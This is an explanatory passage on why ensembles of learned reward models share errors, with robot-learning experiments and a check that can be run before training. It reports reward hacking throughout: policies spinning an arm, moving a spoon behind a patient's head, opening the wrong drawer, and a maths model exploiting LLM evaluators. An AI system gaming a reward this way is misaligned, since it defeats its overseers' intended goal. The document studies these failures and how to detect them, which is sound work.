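When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models remove less than a quarter of the overestimate, and no number of models brings it below about 1.8. Correlated errors also make the ensemble less likely to find a good behaviour. If one more behaviour has a true value of 2, five models with independent errors rank it first about 96% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 53%, and adding more models can raise it only to 62%.

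Another way to express the loss is the number of independent models that would give an equally accurate average:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

A shared error leads to larger overestimates when the robot searches more behaviours. If the robot can choose among 10,000 worthless behaviours instead of 100, an infinitely large ensemble whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 overestimates the chosen one by 2.7, which is more than a single model does with 100. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for errors with no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overestimate among N candidates is at most √(2v log N), where v bounds the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean. Adding models can't lower v below the variance of the error they share.

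Afrin and Shihab also prove that the common error cannot be determined from the scores alone. If a behaviour's true reward were higher by some amount and its common error lower by the same amount, every model's score would stay the same. The ensemble would therefore give waving the same five scores if waving were worth 2 and the models had no common error. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person's label.

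### The same biased recordings

Reward models trained on the same recordings can all pick up a pattern that holds in those recordings but fails elsewhere. Tien and colleagues studied such patterns in simulated robots. For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and used the true reward to compare every pair of the 324 resulting recordings, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward network to these comparisons and then trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps.

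| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the Reacher reaching task, the two-joint arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight had little effect on the predicted reward at the recorded speeds, but a large effect once the arm was spinning.

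The feeding arm moved its spoon behind the person's head because the network had learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, while the distance starts to grow again. The network learned this because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, and both quantities fall during that approach.

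Adding more comparisons of the same kind did not reliably help. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% at feeding but only from 4% to 10% at reaching, where the average true return fell from −13 to −43. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward on the labelled behaviour but further from it on the behaviour that policy training produced.

An ensemble would plausibly have made the same mistakes, because every model would have learned from recordings in which the signed difference and the distance gave almost the same ranking. This is an inference, since Tien and colleagues did not test an ensemble in any of their experiments, including those in the appendices.

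Even if the models had disagreed about the reward for positions behind the head, that would not necessarily have helped. Suppose five models raise the reward by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for every centimetre the spoon moves past the mouth. Their disagreement grows with distance, but their mean grows much faster. The mean minus λ standard deviations keeps rising unless λ is above 6.3, and the lowest of the five rewards rises by 0.8 per centimetre.

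*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, a simulated arm has to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always has the same colour in the labelled recordings. The researchers then swapped the colours and tested reward models trained on camera images.

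| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly, same colours | Comparisons predicted correctly, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. The average on the pulling task is 5%, so the three runs' success rates add up to only 16%. If the runs used the same test pairs, all three models were wrong together on at least 84% of them. Hwang and colleagues did not combine the models, but an ensemble of these three would have shown little disagreement about which cube to pull. The result for pushing is better, so a shortcut in the data does not always produce the same error in every model.

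### The same labelling mistakes

When every model in an ensemble learns from the same people's labels, the models all learn those people's mistakes. Gleave and Irving recount an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of text summaries and ended up with a model that simply copied the opening sentences. The project's researchers thought the labelers, who were short of time, had preferred copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy.

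Giving each model its own random sample of the labels does not remove errors that people make consistently. If people misjudge 30% of plate-wiping clips because the camera hides a gap between the sponge and the plate, about 30% of the plate-wiping clips in each sample will be mislabeled. More labels from the same people and camera would reduce the models' uncertainty without correcting the error.

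Random labelling mistakes are easier to deal with, but they can still do damage. Tien and colleagues simulated people who sometimes choose the worse of two recordings, especially when the two are close, which mislabelled under 3% of the comparisons. Reward models trained on these labels did at least as well on held-out comparisons as those trained on perfect labels, but the policies trained with them did far worse. When all the models in an ensemble train on the same labels, they also share the random mistakes in those labels.

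### Inputs that leave out what matters

If two situations look identical to the reward models, each model has to give them the same score. Suppose a camera cannot show whether a sponge is touching a plate or hovering above it. Every model that uses only this camera must score touching and hovering equally, so the ensemble cannot disagree about which is better, even if its models disagree about what the score should be.

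Tien and colleagues tested this by hiding information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task. The resulting policy moved the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model had the food information, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the policy itself did not need that information.

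A reward model can also fail to use the information it receives. In the itch-scratching task, the reward depends on a combination of contact, movement and force. The network had all the measurements it needed but did not learn the combination, even from more data. Adding an input that directly indicated whether the arm had just scratched sharply increased success. A second network of the same kind, trained on the same low-level measurements, would probably have the same difficulty.

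### Shared pretraining

Large reward models usually start from a pretrained network, and models with the same start may extrapolate alike.

The main test of this is a few years old and used text models. Eisenstein and colleagues built one kind of ensemble from reward models with different pretraining seeds, and another from reward models that shared a pretrained network and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They used each ensemble to choose the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the choices with ordinary outputs.

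| Reward used to choose summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Both ensembles in the table use the plain average. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference overall, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the other rules. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles that varied the pretraining seed.

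Even those ensembles did not stop every exploit. A chatbot trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the labelled answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers. In each case, the individual reward models encouraged the same change.

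Some of these behaviors began as weak patterns in the labels. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training then made the summaries far longer than any they had compared. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

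The larger model that judged the summaries was trained on the same preference data, so it could make the same errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more exploitation. A test of an ensemble can therefore miss a shared error if the evaluator makes it too.

Differences between base models can also carry over into rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared text reward models built on two language model families, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma ones to words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when reward models from both families were trained on identical preference data. The members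 of an ensemble built only on Llama would share its bias, whereas those of a mixed ensemble would at least show some disagreement.

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two texts was better. Their main set had ten judges: five open-weight models, each with two prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

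Three stronger models from different companies were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Retraining the same model with a new seed helped even less. Two judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the effective number of independent judges by just 0.11.

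A policy can find the errors that evaluators in an ensemble share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to maths problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. The model being trained had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong. Robot reward models can also share errors. Luo and colleagues found that training with either of two separately built reward models made the same wrong-object failure more common.

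### Shared backbones and shared targets

The members of an ensemble have even more in common when they are small heads on one backbone. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head's weights near their own random starting values. This stops the heads from all converging on one solution, but it cannot restore information that the backbone has discarded.

Value networks, which estimate future reward, have a similar problem. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied ensembles of these networks in offline reinforcement learning. Many algorithms train every network towards the same pessimistic target, which might value the next state at the mean of the networks' estimates minus their standard deviation. The alternative is to base each network's target on its own estimate and apply pessimism only when choosing actions.

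A shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus. Value networks generalise between actions, so lowering the value of one action can raise the estimate for another. Suppose an estimate depends on two uncertain values with weights of 1 and −1.5, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting each standard deviation before applying the weights raises the estimate by 0.5 (−1 + 1.5). With independent targets, the uncertainties combine before the subtraction. If the two errors are independent, the penalty is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. This penalty can't become a bonus, because a standard deviation is never negative.

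Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems and found that shared targets produced a bonus instead of a penalty somewhere in 221 of them. They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes using recordings of it running along other routes. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely at the harder navigation tasks, whether they had four networks or 64. On the two largest mazes, ensembles with independent targets scored 47 and 58 with four networks, and 73 and 71 with 64. Implicit Q-learning, which has no such penalty, scored 40 and 48.

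The code for the two kinds of target differed by only two lines. Training with 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ensembles that needed less computation, including one with separate heads on a shared backbone, were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. They did well on simpler walking tasks, where staying close to the recordings was often enough.

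These experiments used the true reward, so they show why independence matters for estimating values, but they don't show that it corrects a learned reward. The penalties that worked were large, at four or eight standard deviations, and the researchers reported the best settings for each task.

### Varying models, data and sensors

One remedy is to make the models less alike, but independent errors are useful only if the added models are also accurate enough. Different pretraining seeds helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, and mixing very different models may help more. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 because the two groups made different mistakes. However, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three strong judges from different companies reached 93.3%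 on their own.

Using different sensors could make a robot's reward models differ in ways that changing random seeds cannot. Suppose four reward models use the camera and score waving at 2, while a fifth uses a force sensor in the wrist and scores it at 0 because the sponge never touches the plate. All five score ordinary wiping at about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The mean for waving is 1.6, so a policy trained on the mean still waves. With λ = 1, the pessimistic reward for waving is 0.7, below the 0.84 for wiping, and the minimum for waving is 0. The force-sensor model can therefore change the robot's behaviour, but the engineer had to know that contact mattered before adding the sensor.

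An engineer can check whether the variety has reduced shared mistakes by measuring the models' errors on a small set of trusted labels. The average correlation between those errors may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of the judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. It therefore helps to check which models fail together and on which examples.

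Mistakes in the trusted labels complicate this check. If a person scores a clip too low, every model that scores it correctly seems to overestimate it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference adds its full variance to the apparent common error. For example, a true common variance of 0.2 looks like 0.5 if the person's errors have a variance of 0.3. They propose measuring the models' errors against two references with independent errors, such as a person and a contact sensor, and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements, so that the references' errors cancel on average.

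### Labels that break the correlation

Another remedy is to label examples in which the shortcut and the real goal give different answers. In the cube tasks, where the large cube has always been red, this means comparing a large blue cube with a small red one.

Hwang and colleagues got part of this benefit by training one reward model on all four tasks. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour alone no longer explained all the labels. Accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours rose from 17% to 53%, still barely better than chance.

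They then added a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, represents the recording and the reason as vectors (lists of numbers). It splits the recording's vector into a part that points in the same direction as the reason's vector and a remainder, then trains the model to explain the person's choice using the first part. A stricter version requires the remainder to contribute equally to both recordings' rewards, which discourages the model from using colour.

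Accuracy on the picking task rose to 96% when the comparisons included reasons. In a version that used measurements instead of images, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped ordinary reward learning, but raised ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking to 91%. When only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons, accuracy was still 78%, against 54% for an ordinary reward model with no reasons.

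These results show that the right information can correct an error that more of the same labels would not fix. The test was favourable, however, because a program wrote the reasons and always named the correct feature. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, and even a correct reason will not help if the robot's inputs do not include the relevant feature.

### Active queries in Confusing Minigrid

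An algorithm might find the comparisons on which a shortcut fails, even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* with Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid tasks with misleading patterns built into the recordings.

In three tasks, the agent must reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal is usually in the same place or the object to fetch usually has the same colour. At most 10% of the recordings have low returns, to imitate real data collection, where serious failures are expensive.

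The researchers compared random questions with two standard kinds of active query. One chooses the pair with the highest information gain, and the other, *volume removal*, chooses the pair whose answer should rule out the most reward functions. They also tested their own method, IMPEC, which asks people to place selected recordings in a ranked list. A recording's position implies how it compares with every other recording in the list, so ranking 30 different recordings gives up to 435 comparisons.

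The table gives the average true return over five training runs.

| Task | Random questions | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal moved | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Fetching a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Going to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

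Neither standard method differed significantly from random questions on any task, and the lowest p-value for an improvement was 0.20. With only five runs per task, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it provides no evidence that ordinary active queries reliably solve the problem.

These methods rely on uncertainty, so they can miss the error if all the plausible reward functions favour still water. The recordings also have to include examples of the agent stopping away from the goal. If 2% of recordings show this, about 12 of 300 random pairs will include one.

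IMPEC did better, although the evidence is modest. The p-value was 0.01 on the lava task with a moved goal, between 0.08 and 0.10 on three other tasks, and higher on the remaining two. In a separate test with 25 runs, the final policy failed twice with IMPEC and six times with random questions. It also failed six times with information gain but no ranked list, and four times with the ranked list but randomly chosen recordings. The ranking therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of recordings.

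With 900 randomly chosen comparisons, some runs still learned the wrong goal. With 1,500, ten times as many as in the initial set given to IMPEC, the results were about as consistent as IMPEC's. This suggests that the recordings contained enough evidence against the shortcut, but that finding it with random questions took many comparisons.

### Correcting the reward during training

If the recordings lack suitable examples, people can instead label the high-scoring behaviour that policy training produces. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this. In each round, they took ten recordings of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and trained the reward model and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted comparisons accurately, but the policy still performed badly.

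They describe this experiment as preliminary, and its result conflicts with Bakshi and Bose's finding that labels on a planner's own behaviour helped more than a disagreement penalty. Perhaps each correction removed one exploit and the policy then found another. Bakshi and Bose's planner had fewer opportunities to find new exploits because it considered only noisy versions of a competent policy's actions.

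Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy near the labelled behaviour. They trained a classifier to distinguish that behaviour from an earlier policy's, and used its output as a penalty. The results got worse at every penalty strength they tried. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, and the policy apparently learned to exploit its errors as well as the reward model's.

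## Errors shared by general-purpose robot reward models

Most of the reward models in the preceding experiments learn one task from labels for that task. A *general-purpose robot reward model* is a large vision-language model that scores a robot's performance from a video and a written instruction, and it works across many robots and tasks. Engineers can easily build an ensemble by downloading several of these models and comparing their scores, without collecting any labels. But RoboReward and Robometer, which come from different teams, both overrate robots that do the right thing to the wrong object.

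### From a video to a reward

RoboReward uses a video and an instruction to score a finished attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues fine-tune versions of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The roughly 45,000 training examples come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and from RoboArena, where people grade robots' attempts at everyday tasks.

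The demonstrations all succeed, so the model would learn little about failure from them alone. Lee and colleagues therefore turn some successes into failures. They keep a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but change the instruction to cleaning the pot, or they cut the video off before the robot finishes. Adding these artificial failures reduced the smaller model's average error on 2,831 human-checked test examples from 1.45 points to 0.85.

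Robometer gives a reward at every frame. Liang and colleagues start from the 4-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen3-VL and add three outputs: the progress so far, the probability that the task is complete, and, when the model receives two videos, which one does the task better. The third output lets them train on failed attempts without estimating how much progress each one made, because they only need to know that a success is better than a failure. Their training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They also pair videos with instructions for other tasks and set the progress target to zero, and they play parts of videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work.

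Both models therefore build on the same family of pretrained models and share some training data, since Robometer's training set also includes recordings from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena.

### Results in robot learning

Both models can train real robots. With RoboReward-8B, a robot arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With success labels from a person, the same arm reached 75% and 90%. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that reward models with lower error on held-out recordings produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

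Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward-4B on another arm. Success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

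In an outside comparison, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (*Large Reward Models*, 2026) found smaller effects. They refined a policy that already succeeded 55.6% of the time on simulated manipulation tasks. Its success rate rose to 57.4% with Robometer and 60.7% with the simulator's own reward, but fell to 53.4% with RoboReward-8B. They trained only one policy per reward, so differences this small could be due to chance.

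### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues measured wrong-object failures with a simulated arm that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer opening if the arm pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task.

The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on different rewards, using three to five runs for each, and tested every resulting policy from the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

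| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on the true reward barely changed the number of wrong-drawer openings, so the task and the training algorithm do not explain the increase. The published recipe penalizes the robot for each step until Robometer detects success. In a separate set of attempts, this detector signaled success for 89% of wrong-drawer openings but only 73% of actual successes, and on average it did so about 60 steps earlier for the wrong drawer.

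The effect also appeared on a physical arm, where the researchers tested the starting policy and the simulation-trained policies on a matching cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Policies trained on true completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials and succeeded in 20.0%. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer openings between Robometer training and true-completion training has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so Robometer training clearly led to more of these errors, though how many more is uncertain.

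The usual accuracy check misses this error. In the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success got a higher Robometer score than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer opening, the success scored higher only 54% of the time. The overall figure is high because 352 of the 424 failures were ordinary ones, such as never moving a drawer, and successes outscored those 91% of the time.

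Robometer and RoboReward-8B detect that a drawer has opened but do not reliably distinguish the drawer named in the instruction from another. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer gave a higher average score to attempts that opened the middle drawer (0.75) than to those that opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, with an average of 4.91 compared with 4.83. Robometer does respond to the type of task, since its scores fell close to zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup.

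### Why success and failure rise together

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward minus a closeness penalty. The best policy under this objective changes the probability of each attempt as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The closeness penalty is strong when β is large, so the policy changes little. In that case exp(reward / β) is close to 1 + reward / β. If an outcome has probability p and average reward m, and all attempts together have average reward M, its new probability is roughly

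p × (1 + (m − M) / β)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it is compared with, even if a successful attempt would score higher.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 overall, which implies an average of about 0.18 for ordinary failures. If β is 1 and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, successes rise from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 18%, while ordinary failures fall from 69% to 58%.

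When applied to the individual scores, with β chosen to match the reward gained in training, the formula predicts that success will rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula only reweights attempts the starting policy already makes, so it leaves out anything new the policy learns.

Under stronger optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. In another experiment, the researchers froze the policy and trained only the selection among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that influence its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is familiar over-optimisation, but the same reward model raised success in the main experiment.

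Which attempts to compare depends on which ones training can replace with one another. In a second task, the arm must stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. The starting policy chooses a cube mainly by its position, so training tends to replace correct stacks with wrong ones or the reverse. For training to favor wrong stacks, they therefore have to outscore correct ones, not just the average attempt.

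Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position. Before training, the researchers used this pattern to predict whether wrong stacks would increase in three arrangements. They predicted an increase with a nearly red decoy in the second position, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase with the cubes swapped, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. They also correctly predicted no increase for a third arrangement, which mixed nearly red and blue decoys.

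### Would combining the models help?

The published averages allow a rough test of an ensemble on the drawer task. RoboReward's scores are rescaled here from 1–5 to 0–1.

| Reward | Wrong-drawer openings | All attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.78 | 0.555 | 0.225 |

Wrong-drawer openings still score well above average on the combined reward, so by the rule, training on it would make them more common. The models use different scales, one a success probability and the other a graded score, so equal weights may not give them equal influence. But both models score these openings above average, so any weighted average with positive weights does too. Much of this overestimate is an error shared by both models, which averaging does not remove.

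This is a calculation rather than a training result, since Luo and colleagues did not train on a combination of Robometer and RoboReward in the main experiments or the appendices. The only ensemble they describe is a set of three small networks that checks whether the correct cube is on the block.

The effect of a disagreement penalty depends on both models' scores for each attempt, so it cannot be determined from the averages. The penalty could make things worse. If RoboReward's score were always higher than Robometer's, the standard deviation of the two scores would average 0.24 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.33 for all attempts. Subtracting these values from the average scores would leave 0.54 and 0.22, a wider gap than before. The gap would widen because RoboReward's scores are higher overall, which makes the models seem to disagree most about ordinary failures. Centring the scores would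 remove that distortion, but the averages still would not show how much the models disagree about individual wrong-drawer openings.

Taking the minimum has the same problem. On the raw scales, Robometer's score would probably be the lower one most of the time, and training on Robometer alone already produces the failure. On centred scales, the minimum would help only if at least one model gave low scores to many wrong-drawer openings.

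In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues built three reward models from Qwen3-VL: one for progress, one for completion and one that compares the current frame with an earlier one. Used separately, they produced policies with 56.6% to 58.9% success. Training on their sum gave 55.3%, slightly below the starting policy. This is weak evidence against combining models, because the three rewards have different scales and each figure again comes from one trained policy. The experiment did not test pessimism.

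### Exploitation without unfamiliar behaviour

Pessimism is easiest to justify when a policy finds high scores in situations that nobody has recorded. The drawer failures were different, because the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 72 of 512 simulated attempts before any reinforcement learning. Training only had to make this behaviour more frequent.

In experiments with another starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Across five runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer openings, and 50 wrong-drawer openings became successes.

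Staying close to the starting policy offers limited protection against this. Policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy as those trained on true task completion, yet they opened the wrong drawer much more often. Stopping training earlier reduced the increase in wrong-drawer openings, but it also reduced the improvement in success.

Behaviour that the policy often produces can be rare in the reward model's training data. Robometer's examples of mismatched instructions come from other tasks, and a model can probably reject many of them without working out which of two drawers the instruction means. More suitable labels could therefore correct the error. But disagreement between the models may not reveal this gap in the training data, since both give high scores to the wrong drawer.

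Asking people about high-scoring attempts would expose this error quickly. In the experiments with the second starting policy, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest out of nearly 21,000.

### Three models that overrate the same failures

Reward models that aren't built on Qwen3-VL also share errors. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models with different designs. ReWiND is trained on expert recordings and artificial failures made from them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to judge progress in a video. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress.

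One evaluation used real robot attempts from RoboArena to measure how often each of three general-purpose reward models ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as a human evaluator. The models agreed with the evaluator 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50%.

The recorded scores include cases where several models make the same error, which these percentages do not show. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was instructed to avoid, and all three models gave rising rewards during the collision. In another, a robot spills some of the nuts it is pouring onto a plate, and the rewards from ReWiND and GVL kept rising.

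If three models were each right 57% of the time, a majority vote would be right only 60% of the time, even if their errors were independent.

Tian and colleagues attribute the overrating to a shortage of recorded failures. Robot datasets mostly contain successful demonstrations, partly because failures are costly to collect and partly because researchers discard them. The models can therefore learn that signs of progress accompany success, but not which details make an attempt unacceptable.

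Tian and colleagues also argue that better uncertainty estimates would not make this extra data unnecessary, because it is very hard to calibrate how often a model rewards failures when it has seen only successes. They do not test this claim experimentally, and it applies less directly to RoboReward and Robometer, which did train on some failures. They also argue that the information cameras miss, such as contact forces, cannot explain all of the errors, because people judged these attempts correctly without it.

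### Disagreement between wordings

A general-purpose reward model can also give the same robot video different scores when only the wording of the instruction changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* by rewording the instruction for each video. A model gave one video a score of 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

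The benchmark has 2,390 videos and 21,673 rewordings. Three language models checked each rewording and rejected any that seemed to change the meaning. The table shows how often a reward model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5) under different wordings.

| Reward model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action described as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
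| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

The general models in this test are no longer the newest. RoboReward was more consistent than nearly all of them despite its small size, but the test videos come from its own benchmark and so resemble its training data. When models chose the best of several recorded attempts, those with more contradictions chose worse attempts, even when their average errors were similar.

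An engineer could measure disagreement without training another model by scoring each video under ten rewordings of the instruction, then lowering the reward where the scores vary. This should reduce rewards that depend on the instruction's exact wording. It would probably not detect attempts that use the wrong drawer, because Robometer's average score for those attempts stayed between 0.60 and 0.64 whichever drawer the instruction named. Rewording the instruction is unlikely to change the score much if naming a different drawer barely changes it.

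Wording can also make reward models disagree when there is no exploitation. If two models receive different phrasings of the same task, a disagreement penalty may lower the reward for a correct attempt because one model handles its phrasing badly. Giving every model the same set of phrasings and averaging each model's rewards over them before measuring disagreement would separate the effect of wording from that of exploitation.

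### Adding examples of failure

Tian and colleagues tested their proposed remedy by adding information about failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Descriptions with videos improved ranking accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. Videos with a reward for each moment improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The researchers generated these rewards with GVL itself and kept the ones that agreed with a person's preference. They did not train a robot on the improved scores.

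Adding failed attempts to the training data also improved Robometer. Liang and colleagues measured how well it ranked attempts of different quality on simulated tasks that were new to it. Its score rose from 0.74 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

The full versions of Robometer and RoboReward both learned from failures and still rewarded actions on the wrong drawer, so the kind of failure in the training data matters. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. They did not retrain either general-purpose model this way, but they trained a small classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts, 91 of them successful. Many of these attempts came from policies already trained on a learned reward.

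The table shows what happened when they used this classifier as a reward, starting from the second policy.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the two scores keeps the reward low whenever either model's score is low. This worked here because the classifier did not share Robometer's error. But the classifier did just as well alone, so Robometer added nothing measurable. The classifier also learned from simulator labels for this one task, and general-purpose models are supposed to remove the need to collect such labels.

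### Checking a reward before training

The rule for which outcomes grow leads to a test that requires no training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a particular kind of failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Reject the reward if that kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace.

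Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this test, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The test would also have worked on the physical robot, where Robometer's average score was 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-drawer openings and 0.10 for all of that policy's attempts.

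The test can only find failures that somebody has thought to label. It also predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size, and the prediction is exact only for weak optimisation. Still, it should be much more informative than overall accuracy. Across the drawer runs in which the policy chose among 24 noise patterns, the gap in average score correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer openings, while Robometer's accuracy at telling successes from wrong-drawer openings correlated with that change at only 0.10.

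Engineers could run the same test on an ensemble before training a robot. They would score each attempt with every model, calculate the minimum or the penalised reward, and check whether wrong-drawer openings still score above average, which the published averages don't show.

### Removing credit for the wrong object

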